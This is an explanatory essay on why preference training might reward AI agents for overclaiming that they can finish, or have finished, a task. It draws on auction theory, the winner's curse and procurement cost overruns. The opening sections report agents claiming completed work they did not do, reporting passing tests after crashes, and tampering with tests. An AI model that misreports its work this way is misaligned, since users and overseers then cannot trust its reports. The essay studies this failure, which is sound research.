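# Why preference training may reward AI agents that overclaim they can finish a task

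## What overclaiming is and how approval enters an agent's training

An AI agent overclaims when it promises more work than it can do or reports more than it has done. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands and editing code, and then writes a message about the result. Suppose a company asks an agent to convert its billing software to a newer programming language, but the machine lacks a tool the agent needs for the database code. The agent could promise to convert every file and have every test pass. Or it could offer to convert most of the files and explain that the database code will stay as it is because the tool is missing. The database code stays unconverted either way, but a customer who sees only the two messages could easily prefer the first. Developers train AI models partly on preferences like this.

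The promise is a *feasibility claim*, a statement made before the work that the agent can complete the task, with or without a stated probability. A *completion claim* is a statement made after the work that the agent did all or part of the task. Either is an *overclaim* if it overstates the agent's chance of success or the work it did. An *admission* is a response in which the agent says it cannot do the task, did not do it, or did only part of it. The migration is an *infeasible task*, one that the agent cannot complete with the tools, information or abilities it has.

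This definition does not refer to intent. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule for completion claims in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Under their rule, an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts, for instance by saying it read a file it never opened. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, instead compares the claim with the result. It defines an overclaim as reporting success on an attempt that an automatic verifier marked as a failure, and an *underclaim* as reporting failure on an attempt that succeeded.

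The two rules can classify the same case differently. A robot agent that performs every movement it reports but misjudges from the camera image where the cup ended up overclaims only under the robotics rule. A reviewing agent that skips three files but reports reading them all overclaims under Smyth and colleagues' rule, even if its verdict on the code is right. Both count as overclaims here because in each case the agent claims more than it did or achieved.

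A claim can also be unsupported without being false. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish claims that contradict an agent's records from claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond those records. For example, an agent may say "The fix works" without good grounds, and the claim may still turn out to be true. Yang, He and colleagues do not consider a missing test enough to call a report unfaithful, and they note that an agent can describe unfinished work accurately or successful work inaccurately.

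### Neighbouring failures

Hallucination is the concept most similar to overclaiming. People usually judge a hallucination against the input or against facts about the world, as Smyth and colleagues note, whereas they check an overclaim against the agent's own record of actions. An invented date in a history answer is only a hallucination. An agent that offers to run code when it has no tool for doing so is harder to classify. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the safety report on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, classifies such cases as "input hallucinations" because the model misdescribes its own context. They are also overclaims, because they are unsupported feasibility claims, so there seems little point in choosing between the labels.

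*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines sycophancy as over-agreeing with a user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even when this makes the answer less truthful. An agent can overclaim even when the user has stated no belief. But if a customer writes "this should be a quick job, right?" and the agent confirms it, the answer is both sycophantic and an overclaim. One could test how much the sycophancy contributes by deleting the customer's remark and checking whether the agent still promises a quick job.

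An overclaim is deliberate deception only if the agent represents the truth and aims to make someone believe otherwise. If an agent's log shows the test suite crashing and its final message reports that all tests pass, the log is enough to establish that the agent overclaimed. It isn't enough to establish whether the agent lost track of the crash during a long session or hid it.

Lack of skill is hard to separate from overclaiming because the two often occur together. Yang and colleagues describe a real case in which a user asked an agent to repair a program that kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every database instruction because each chunk of instructions began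 with a comment line. The bug reflected a lack of skill, while the word "ensures" was the overclaim. If the agent had instead reported that it had added the code and that a restart would show whether it worked, the report would have been accurate despite the bug.

### Training on approval

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further in stages. One part of this, *preference training*, adjusts the model towards outputs that people, or models used in their place, prefer in comparisons or ratings. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps.

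Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text. Then a *rater*, the person or model whose approval supplies the training signal, compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A separate *reward model* learns from many such picks to score any response. Finally, the model being trained writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model being trained so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the picks as noisy, partial observations of an underlying utility function, which the reward model is trained to estimate. Other methods, most prominently Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the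 compared pairs.

Lambert also notes that the response a rater chooses is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that sometimes every response is wrong. When two attempted migrations both fail, the rater still chooses one. If raters tend to choose the one with the more confident message, the reward model can learn to score confident messages highly, and it will then do the same for responses no rater has seen. The *approval gap* is how much more approval a claim of success gets than an admission of failure, for the same underlying work. If the gap is zero, approval gives an agent no reason to overclaim.

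Approval can also come from ordinary use, without anyone being asked to make comparisons. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training on conversations between Alibaba's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each user reply as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous turn. "No, revert it" counts as negative. Accepting the result and moving on to a new request can count as positive, though the labelling model was told to choose neutral when in doubt. Training then made the approved stretches of the assistant's work more likely and the disapproved stretches less likely.

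Excluding each conversation's opening request, 3.5% of the labels were positive, 20.0% negative and 76.6% neutral, so most of the non-neutral labels were complaints. The effect on overclaiming is unclear. An engineer who runs the code and finds it broken will complain, which penalizes the agent for its false claim, but one who trusts the agent's report won't. The Qwen Team regards user judgements as relatively robust because they depend on whether the result was useful. That is plausible for professional programmers, but perhaps less so for customers who cannot read the code.

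### Training on outcome checks

An *outcome check* tests whether the agent completed the task, not how the response reads. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost with a request for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The explanation has no single right answer, so somebody has to judge its clarity and helpfulness. The function can be tested by running it and checking that the tenth number is 55. Most commonly, the model earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

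For larger software tasks, the Qwen Team builds its checks from real project histories. It takes a past code change that resolved a reported problem, separates the repair from its accompanying tests, and restores the software to its broken state. It keeps the tests only if they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The agent must then write its own repair. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, applies the same idea to agents that operate online tools. Once the agent stops, a program inspects the state of the server and gives a reward of 1.0 if it meets the task's criteria and 0.0 if it does not.

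A check like this does not score the agent's message, so neither a false report nor an honest one earns anything extra. In the migration example, both agents would score zero, and training would not favor the one that mentioned the missing tool. *Rufus-Air* also drops tasks that the current model never solves, because the algorithm learns nothing from a task on which every attempt scores zero. Together with its other filters, this cuts about 10,000 tasks to about 2,000. Dropping these tasks makes sense for efficiency, but it also gives the agent little practice with tasks it ought to decline, a side effect the recipe does not discuss. In this simple form, outcome checks seem neither to encourage overclaiming nor to cure it. They can also misjudge whether a task was completed, since the Qwen Team warns that incorrect solutions sometimes pass the tests and that agents can pass by tampering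 with the tests.

Current agents receive both kinds of training. Lambert notes that reasoning models, which developers train heavily on verifiable rewards, still go through large amounts of RLHF. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes using both in reinforcement learning. Rule-based checkers score logic and code. For requests without a checkable answer, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response. When the agent writes a research report, a language model marks each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. *GLM-5* (2026), another technical report, describes a blend of fixed rules, trained scoring models and language-model judges. So nobody can tell from an overclaim alone which part of a released agent's training, if any, produced it.

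### Calibration and discrimination

Some feasibility claims include a probability, and these probabilities can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* means that the stated probabilities match the actual success rate, so about 70% of the tasks to which an agent gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

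An agent can have either without the other. Imagine two agents facing the same ten tasks, of which each will complete the same five.

| | Stated for the five it will complete | Stated for the five it will fail | Average stated | Real success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 95% | 85% | 90% | 50% | 1.0 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in deciding which tasks to hand over. Agent B ranks the tasks perfectly but overstates its chances by 40 percentage points on average. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also separate these two properties, measuring overconfidence as the average predicted success rate minus the true one, and discrimination by AUROC. Here, AUROC is the share of the 25 possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the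 success got the higher probability, counting ties as half. Chance would give a score of 0.5.

An agent whose 85% estimates are accurate still fails about one in seven of those tasks, so a single failure does not prove an overclaim. Agent B overclaims because it fails every task to which it gives an 85% chance of success. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so training that raised all of an agent's estimates without reordering them would harm its calibration without affecting its discrimination. Barkan and colleagues also distinguish confidence before an attempt from confidence after it, which corresponds to the difference between feasibility claims and completion claims.

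### The argument

The case that preference training favours overclaiming rests on four premises:

1. Raters approve more of claims that the agent can do, or has done, a task than they approve of admissions.
2. Raters often judge without an outcome check.
3. Training moves the model towards what raters approve.
4. The habit carries over to real tasks.

If the first is false, there is no approval gap for training to act on. If the second is false, raters see the unconverted database code, and the false promise loses its advantage. The third nearly describes the purpose of preference training, so the main doubt is how strong the effect is. Approval competes with other training signals, and its influence could be small. The fourth is needed because the responses that raters compare may be short and simple, while agents in use can work for hours on tasks unlike anything in the comparisons. If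 all four are true, an agent would overclaim more than it would have without preference training, but how much more would remain unknown.

Smyth and colleagues similarly suggest that a report disclosing partial work may get a lower rating than one claiming completeness, so that training would penalise disclosure. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it. They also describe a rival account that doesn't depend on disclosure being rated lower. If the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports, training never separates doing the work from reporting it done. The difference shows only later, when the work takes more effort but reporting it done is still easy. Overclaims by released agents would fit either account.

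When a buyer gives a contract to the lowest bidder, the winner tends to be the one who most underestimated the cost. This is known as the winner's curse. A rater who picks the most promising of several responses without seeing the work may similarly favour optimistic estimates.

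## Why the winning bid tends to be too optimistic

Suppose five builders bid to repair a bridge, and the lowest bid wins. None of them knows how much of the concrete under the road surface has decayed, so each has to estimate the cost. Even if their estimates are right on average, the winner's is probably too low. How much this matters depends on why the estimates differ.

### Common and private values

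In a *common-value* auction, the thing for sale is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows exactly how much. Oil drilling rights are the standard example, since a tract holds the same oil whoever pumps it. In a *private-value* auction, the bidders' values differ and each bidder knows its own, as when collectors bid for a painting they want to hang at home. In a procurement tender, firms bid to supply something, the lowest bid wins, and the unknown quantity is the cost of the work.

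Most construction tenders combine private and common cost components. Bilginsoy (1999), in *Labor Market Regulation and the Winner’s Curse*, treats a crew's productivity, a firm's overhead and its expected workload as private, and natural conditions and the future state of the labor market as common. De Silva and Rosa (2025), in *Winner’s Curse and Entry in Highway Procurement*, model a firm's cost as a private component multiplied by a common one. In the bridge contracts they study, firms may not fully know the soil conditions until they start digging.

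Suppose one firm estimates the bridge repair at 88 while the others estimate about 100. If the firm owns a quarry next to the site, there is no winner's curse, because its costs really are lower and it will earn the profit it planned. But if every firm would pay the same for stone and this one has misread the drawings, it will suffer the winner's curse by winning a contract that costs 100 to carry out.

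### How far the winner's estimate falls short

In a pure common-value example, the job would cost any firm exactly 100. Each firm's estimate is 100 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. About two thirds of estimates therefore fall between 90 and 110, and a randomly chosen firm's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

If all the firms in a tender add the same profit margin, the firm with the lowest estimate wins. Its estimate is above 100 only if every firm's estimate is, which has a probability of (1/2)^n for n firms. This is about 3% with five firms and about 0.1% with ten.

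The average size of the error follows from the same reasoning. If F(x) is the probability that a single estimate falls below x, then the lowest of n estimates falls below x with probability 1 − (1 − F(x))ⁿ. The average of that distribution is

average lowest estimate = 100 − 10 × k(n),

where k(n) is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the most extreme of n estimates on one side and the true value. *The Winner’s Curse and Linkage*, a textbook section on auctions, lists k(n) as 0.56 for two bidders, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The table below uses these values and assumes that every firm adds 10 to its estimate for profit.

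| Number of firms | Average lowest estimate | Shortfall from true cost | Average winning bid | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 110.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 94.4 | 5.6 | 104.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 91.5 | 8.5 | 101.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 88.4 | 11.6 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| 10 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 94.6 | −5.4 |
| 50 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 87.5 | −12.5 |

With five bidders, the winner loses money because the buyer pays 98.4 for work that costs 100, assuming the contractor finishes at the agreed price. The other firms lose only what they spent preparing their bids. With two bidders, the winner still makes money, but only 4.4 when it expected 10. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, counts both cases as versions of the curse because the winner is unhappy with the result either way.

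The shortfall also grows in proportion to the noise in the firms' estimates. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 10, the shortfall with five bidders would be 2.3, and a margin of 10 would easily cover it.

### Bid shading

A firm can allow for the curse before it bids by working out what the job will probably cost if its estimate turns out to be the lowest of five. In the example, that is its estimate plus 11.6. If every firm adds 11.6 and then 10 for profit, the winning bid averages 110 and the winner earns what it planned. Economists call this correction *bid shading*. It means bidding less than one's estimate suggests in an auction that the highest bidder wins, and bidding more in procurement.

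In De Silva and Rosa's model, a bid is the sum of an expected cost and a markup, and competition moves the two in opposite directions. The expected cost rises with the number of rivals because it allows for the chance that a winning firm was too optimistic. The markup falls because a firm facing more rivals has to accept less profit to win. Theoretical work that Bilginsoy cites suggests that the rise in expected cost outweighs the fall in markup from around three or four bidders. So if contractors shade their bids in a common-value tender, more competition can raise bids, whereas in a private-value tender it should lower them. Several of the field studies below rely on this difference.

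Thaler notes that if all bidders were rational there would be no winner's curse, because each would already have corrected its bid. A winner could still lose money on a particular contract through bad luck, but winners would not lose on average. One might also expect firms that keep underbidding to learn or go bankrupt.

A firm that corrects alone doesn't gain much, though. If it adds the extra 11.6 while its four rivals add nothing, it will win about 3.5% of tenders instead of 20% and earn an average of about 3 on each one it wins. Thaler suggests that such a firm explain the curse to its competitors. He points out that Capen, Clapp and Campbell, the three oil company engineers who first described the curse, did this when they published their analysis in 1971.

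### Laboratory auctions

Thaler describes the best-known experiment, in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 sealed-bid auctions, four in each of 12 classes of MBA students at Boston University. The students bid on jars that each held $8 worth of coins, or of objects such as paper clips that had a stated value. The highest bidder received the jar's value minus the bid. The students also estimated each jar's value, and the best guesser in each class won $2.

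The students' average estimate was $5.13, well below the true value of $8.00. This pessimism should have protected them from overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. The students received no feedback until the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether beginners would learn to avoid such losses.

John Kagel and Dan Levin gave their subjects more chance to learn. They drew the value of an object at random and gave each bidder a private signal within a known distance of it. After each round, they posted the bids and credited the winner with the profit or loss. Groups of three to five bidders earned about 65% of the profit that theory predicts for bidders who correct fully. Groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction, when full correction would have earned them $4.68. In theory, bidders should be more cautious in a larger group, but the subjects bid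 more aggressively.

Another experiment isolates the mistake by removing the rival bidders. The subject offers to buy a company whose value to its present owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that at least matches it. Most subjects offered between $50 and $75, probably because the average value to the buyer is $75. But if the owner accepts $60, the company is worth between $0 and $60 to the owner, or $30 on average. It is then worth an average of $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Every positive offer loses money on average for the same reason. When 69 MBA students played this game 20 times for money, with feedback after every round, only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

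Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested whether professionals bid better than students, using managers of construction firms in laboratory auctions that the lowest bidder won. The students lost money in both small and large groups, and the managers did no better or worse. Yet the managers regularly bid for real contracts, and their firms were still in business. Dyer, Kagel and Levin concluded that the managers relied on rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but didn't help in a laboratory without the familiar cues. If so, the managers had not grasped the general principle, but we can't tell from the experiment whether their real bids were too low.

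### Oil companies and contractors

The strongest field evidence for the winner's curse comes from oil. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, so the companies must have differed widely in their estimates or their bidding strategies. Thaler also reports a study by Walter Mead and colleagues of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, issued between 1954 and 1969. They calculated that the buyers lost an average of $192,128 per lease in present value. 62% of the leases were dry and only 22% were profitable. The average loss is stronger evidence of overbidding than the share of dry leases, because a few rich fields could pay for many dry ones.

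Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau analyzed the same lease sales with a lower discount rate and some other changes in assumptions, and found that the companies made a profit instead of a loss. They also calculated the factor by which each of 18 frequent bidders should have multiplied all its bids to earn the most, assuming its rivals' bids stayed the same. For 12 of them the factor was below one, which means that they had bid too much. The median was 0.68, and Texaco's factor was 0.15. These companies overbid but still made money, which is the milder version of the curse.

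The winner's curse seems to be less of a danger in construction. Bilginsoy studied 452 bids for 54 public school projects in British Columbia between 1989 and 1995. In the earlier part of that period, the winning bid was on average only 1.91% below the next-lowest one. He contrasts this with a gap of about 50% for offshore oil. Dyer and Kagel made a similar comparison in 1996 and concluded that the curse is a much smaller risk for contractors than for oil companies. They also listed ways contractors can escape it, such as charging more for later changes to the work.

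Bidders still have something to fear. In those earlier school tenders, which drew about eight bidders each, the bids for a given school had a standard deviation of roughly 4% of the average price. If all of that spread came from errors in estimating a shared cost, a winner that hadn't adjusted its bid for this effect would underestimate the cost by about 6%. Some of the spread surely reflected real differences between firms, so the true figure is probably lower, but a few percent can still be most of a contractor's profit.

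Bilginsoy mainly tested whether contractors raise their bids to guard against the winner's curse. In March 1992 the province began to fix wages on public projects. Wages made up about 30% of construction costs, so the policy removed some of the uncertainty that all the bidders shared. Before the change, contractors bid higher when they faced more competitors, as they should if they are guarding against the curse. Afterwards they bid lower, which is what the theory predicts when costs are mostly private. The pattern fits the theory well, but only 25 of the tenders came before the change, and the test is indirect. Bilginsoy assumed that contractors bid optimally and inferred the kind of uncertainty from their behavior. He could not compare bids with true costs because architects' estimates existed for only some projects and were sometimes out of date.

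Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, found similar evidence in bids for New Jersey state highway contracts. They fitted a model in which costs could have both private and common components, then simulated adding more bidders. For a large subset of the contracts, the median cost to the state rose with the number of bidders. In a 2001 draft, Hong and Shum estimated a rise of about 15% when the number of bidders went from three to six, but the size is uncertain because the estimate in Hong's 2000 draft was about 30%. The 2000 draft also found that auctions for general highway work were very close to pure common-value auctions, while bridge repair costs had a substantial private component.

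De Silva and Rosa found a smaller effect in Oklahoma's bridge contracts from 1997 to 1999. They estimated that uncertainty about costs accounted for 20.6% of the variation in the firms' private signals (measured in logarithms). Without that uncertainty, and hence without the curse, the lowest bids on a typical project would have been 4.4% lower and 4.6% more firms would have entered. Contractors bid higher to protect themselves from the curse, so the buyer pays more.

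These highway studies provide limited evidence on whether contractors correct for the winner's curse, because both models assume that bidders correct as theory prescribes. They estimate how large the correction is if firms make it. A firm that made only half the correction would not fit the model, but the difference might appear in the estimates as lower uncertainty or a different cost.

In another study of highway procurement, Somaini found that some of the largest firms did not bid lower on projects near their competitors' plants, where they should have faced stiffer competition. These firms may have been guarding against the winner's curse, but Somaini warns that the same pattern can arise when costs are private but correlated. Experienced contractors probably do correct somewhat for the curse in their own trade, perhaps through rules of thumb. Nobody has shown that they correct for it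 fully, and the laboratory results suggest that the correction does not carry over easily to unfamiliar work.

### The optimizer's curse

The same over-optimism can arise without rivals or money. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler described the *optimizer's curse*, which affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. A manager choosing between research projects is subject to it, and a rater choosing the most promising of several responses may be too.

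*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54. These are the same numbers as in the tender, with the sign reversed because the highest estimate wins instead of the lowest.

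The options need not be equally good. Call the chosen option C and the option that is truly best B. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as B's. Its true value is at most B's true value. It follows that

(estimate of C − value of C) ≥ (estimate of B − value of B).

B is the same option whatever the estimates are, and its estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the disappointment, must therefore average zero or more. Its average is positive if there is any chance that the person picks an option that is truly worse than the best one.

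Larger differences between the options make mistakes rarer and the disappointment smaller. Smith and Winkler illustrated this by simulating three evenly spaced options, but an error made the effect look too strong. Their 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54 at a spacing of one standard deviation, not the 0.22 first printed, even though the person picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the average disappointment is still 0.21.

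A good choice can still disappoint. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the problem is the forecast, which is too optimistic because the person selected whatever looked good. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Picking the highest estimate also leads to worse choices when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programs. The true effects of all 30 came from the same distribution, but the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large. The evaluator picked one of these poorly measured programs 93% of the time, because large errors produce the highest estimates. Ignoring them and picking the best of the well-measured programs would have saved nearly twice as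 many lives.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it, a method that statisticians call *shrinkage*. In the simplest case,

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior expectation,

where w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

In titotal's example, the true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives around a prior expectation of zero, and the errors on the well-measured programs have a standard deviation of 50. The weight w is therefore 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For the poorly measured programs, the errors have a standard deviation of 200, so w is 0.2 and the same estimate becomes 50. With these adjustments, the evaluator was as likely to underestimate the chosen program as to overestimate it, and chose a well-measured program about 90% of the time.

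The formula needs no term for the number of options, because adding options raises the highest estimate and a higher estimate shrinks by more. Bidders in a common-value tender have a harder task because each sees only their own estimate and has to work out what winning would imply about the others.

### What the result depends on

The winner's curse occurs only when estimates have errors that differ from one another. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate will overstate the value by 5 on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average overstatement is zero. If five builders all rely on the same faulty soil survey, whichever one wins may lose money, but the selection did not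 cause the error.

For the winning bid to be too optimistic on average, the buyer must also choose the winner using those same estimates. If the buyer drew lots among the five builders, the winner's estimate would average 100. The buyer can also avoid the bias by getting a fresh estimate, for example by taking the lowest bid and then asking an engineer who has not seen the bids what the work will cost. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that a person who chooses with one set of unbiased estimates and forecasts with a second, independent set will not be disappointed on average.

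Finally, the correction has to be missing or too small. Shrinkage removes the bias only if the assumed spread of true values is right. People who know little about that spread tend to overestimate it, which leaves their estimates too high. As titotal points out, they cannot look it up because they observe estimates, not true values.

A long record helps bidders correct for this bias. Oil companies, for example, can compare their past estimates with what they found. For online experiments, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tested a form of shrinkage at Meta and found that it reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when its modeling assumptions were substantially wrong. A builder taking on an unfamiliar kind of bridge has no such record and could easily add too little to its estimate without intending to bid low.

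## Why low bids end in cost overruns

The winner's curse explains how a contractor can win with a bid that is too low. In the examples so far, the contractor finished the job at the agreed price and took the loss. In practice, the buyer often pays more than the agreed price. A *cost overrun* is the amount by which the actual cost exceeds the estimate, usually stated as a percentage of the estimate. If a city accepts an estimate of 90 for the bridge repair and pays 117, the overrun is 30%.

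One explanation is honest error. The engineers expected sound concrete and found decay. If such errors are random, they should roughly cancel out over many projects, but they won't if engineers tend to assume that everything will go to plan, which is called *optimism bias*. Another explanation is that somebody expected the repair to cost about 117 and deliberately wrote down 90 to win the contract or the funding. The remaining explanation is selection, meaning that the city had several honest estimates that were right on average and chose a low one.

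More than one of these causes can apply to the same bridge. Selection is the most relevant to AI agents because it requires no dishonesty. If selection were the only cause, hiring engineers who are more honest would not prevent the overruns.

Governments first choose which projects to build, then choose a firm to build each one. The large datasets on overruns mostly concern the choice of projects, while auction theory mostly concerns the choice of firms.

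### Bidding low on purpose

A contractor can know the exact odds of an overrun and still bid less than the job will cost on average. *On Cost Overruns in Procurement* (Birulin and Izmalkov, 2013) describes a simple model in which this happens. The winning bidder first spends a known amount on the project. It may then discover that it has to spend more, and it can either pay or abandon the work. Because the firm has *limited liability*, nobody can force it to finish at a loss.

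Suppose a firm has to spend 80 on the bridge before it can see whether the foundations are sound. There is a 20% chance they are not, in which case finishing costs another 200. The expected cost of the whole job is therefore 80 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. The city pays only when the bridge is finished.

A firm that has to finish the job breaks even with a bid of 120. A firm that can walk away collects its bid 80% of the time and otherwise loses the 80 it has already spent. It breaks even when 0.8 × bid = 80, so it can bid 100. If the foundations are bad, it will leave, because finishing would mean spending another 200 to collect 100. The city then has to pay a replacement firm 220, 200 for the foundations and 20 for taking over a half-finished job.

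The firm can do even better by threatening to leave and then negotiating. It will finish for anything above 200, and the city will pay anything below 220 to avoid hiring a replacement. If they settle on 210, the firm recovers 10 of its initial spending even when the foundations are bad. It now breaks even at a bid of 97.5, since 0.8 × 97.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 80.

| | Firm must finish | Firm can walk away | Firm can renegotiate |
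|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even bid | 120 | 100 | 97.5 |
| City pays if the foundations are sound | 120 | 100 | 97.5 |
| City pays if they are not | 120 | 220 | 210 |
| City's average payment | 120 | 124 | 120 |

If competition pushes bids down to the break-even point, a firm that intends to honor its price will lose to either of the others. The bid of 100 costs the city 4 more on average, despite appearing to save 20, because the city sometimes has to bring in a replacement. With renegotiation, the average payment is 23% above the winning bid, even though the firm estimated the cost correctly, because it bid less than it expected the city to pay.

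Birulin and Izmalkov show that bids also fall as the buyer pays a larger share of the price in advance. If the buyer pays everything up front, firms bid only their initial cost and abandon the project whenever the extra cost appears. In the bridge example, they would bid 80.

Firms with little to lose have an advantage in this kind of competition. If defaulting also cost the firm 40 of its own assets, its break-even bid would rise from 100 to 110, and it would lose to a poorer rival. *Optimal Auctions of Procurement Contracts* (Birulin, 2014) describes a model by Charles Zheng, adapted to procurement by Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, in which all the bidders face the same cost and differ only in the assets they would lose by defaulting. The firm with the fewest assets wins and is also the most likely to default. More than 80,000 contractors in the United States filed for bankruptcy between 1990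 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects and liabilities of over $21 billion, although those figures don't show how many had bid too low.

Daniel Spulber's 1990 model instead assumes that contractors know before the tender how large their overruns could be. According to Birulin's summary, when the contract sets a fixed penalty for default, all the contractors submit the same bid, so the buyer can't use the bids to tell a safe contractor from a risky one. The winner then defaults whenever an overrun occurs. In a related model by Chillemi and Mezzetti, the contractor best suited to the job also has the best alternatives elsewhere, and so is the most likely to quit. The buyer's best policy in that model is to choose the winner by lottery.

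Renegotiation can encourage low bids even when nobody threatens to default. Riordan and Sappington studied a buyer that commits to negotiating the price once the uncertainty is gone. Birulin and Izmalkov point out that contractors may then bid very low to win the contract and raise the price when the buyer can no longer easily replace them.

Design changes create a similar opportunity. Bajari and Tadelis modeled a contractor that knows better than the buyer what a change will cost. The buyer can reduce the number of changes by paying for a more complete design in advance, but this is less worthwhile for complex projects. They concluded that buyers are better off paying a fixed price for simple projects and reimbursing the contractor's costs plus a fee for complex ones. So it may be reasonable to accept some overruns rather than design everything beforehand.

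Makovšek and Bridge (2020) explain in *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs* that a bid shows how much the contractor expects to receive only if the contract covers every contingency. If the contract leaves gaps, the contractor may also expect to earn money from later changes. They also describe work by Goeree and Offerman in which a moderately efficient firm beats a more efficient rival because it is too optimistic about costs that both firms would face. A buyer who sees only the prices cannot tell whether the lowest bidder is efficient, optimistic, short of assets or planning to renegotiate.

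### When the lowest bid reduces default

Birulin's own result is more favorable to low-bid tenders. He compares the usual tender, in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid its own bid, with other formats, including the second-lowest-bid tender, which pays the lowest bidder the amount of the next-lowest bid. Under certain conditions, the usual tender gives the lowest probability of default for any given default penalty.

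Uncertainty about the award makes completion less likely. Suppose the winner has made its initial investment and now faces an extra cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. If the winner will receive 100 for finishing, it finishes whenever the extra cost is below 100, which happens half the time. Before it learns the extra cost, its expected gain from continuing is 25.

Now suppose the award depends on a rival's bid and is equally likely to be 20 or 140. The firm's expected gain is 1 with an award of 20 and 49 with an award of 140, so it still averages 25. But the firm finishes only 10% of the time with the lower award and 70% with the higher one, or 40% on average. The uncertain award therefore leads to more defaults, even though firms value the two arrangements equally when they bid.

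Several conditions have to hold. Nobody knows the size of the overrun until the winner has invested heavily, and the overrun would be the same for any firm. The buyer pays on completion, keeps the value of abandoned work and never renegotiates. The distribution of overruns must also be *log-concave*, which here means that the logarithm of the probability that an overrun falls below a given size rises ever more slowly as that size increases. Many textbook distributions meet this condition, including the one in the example. The ban on renegotiation is harder to satisfy. Birulin notes that a buyer open to renegotiation effectively turns a fixed price into a reimbursement of costs, which changes how firms bid.

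Sarah Parlane reached a similar conclusion in 2003 with a different model. She found that, among efficient tenders that pay only the winner, the lowest-bid format gives the highest expected price and so the smallest chance of bankruptcy.

Both results compare rules for running a tender, not the reliability of bidders within the same tender, so neither implies that the lowest bidder is the safest choice. In Birulin's model, the winner has the lowest initial cost, but it also has the least reason to absorb an overrun because it asked for the least money.

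Between 1998 and 2006, public buyers in Italy had to use average-bid tenders, which favor a bid close to the average over the lowest one. A 2006 reform let them choose between that format and the lowest bid. Birulin's *When the Highest Bidder Loses the Auction*, which cites Decarolis (2009) for this history, suggests that its result helps explain the reform. The model shows why a buyer might want the lowest-bid format, but only data on completed contracts can show whether Italian contractors performed better under it.

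### From the winning bid to the final payment

In 148 public tenders for medium and large construction projects, a public agency estimated the cost of each project before the bidding, and the lowest valid bid won. The average of all the bids was almost identical to the agency's estimate. The winning bid was 8% below the estimate on average, but the agency's final payments were 16% above it.

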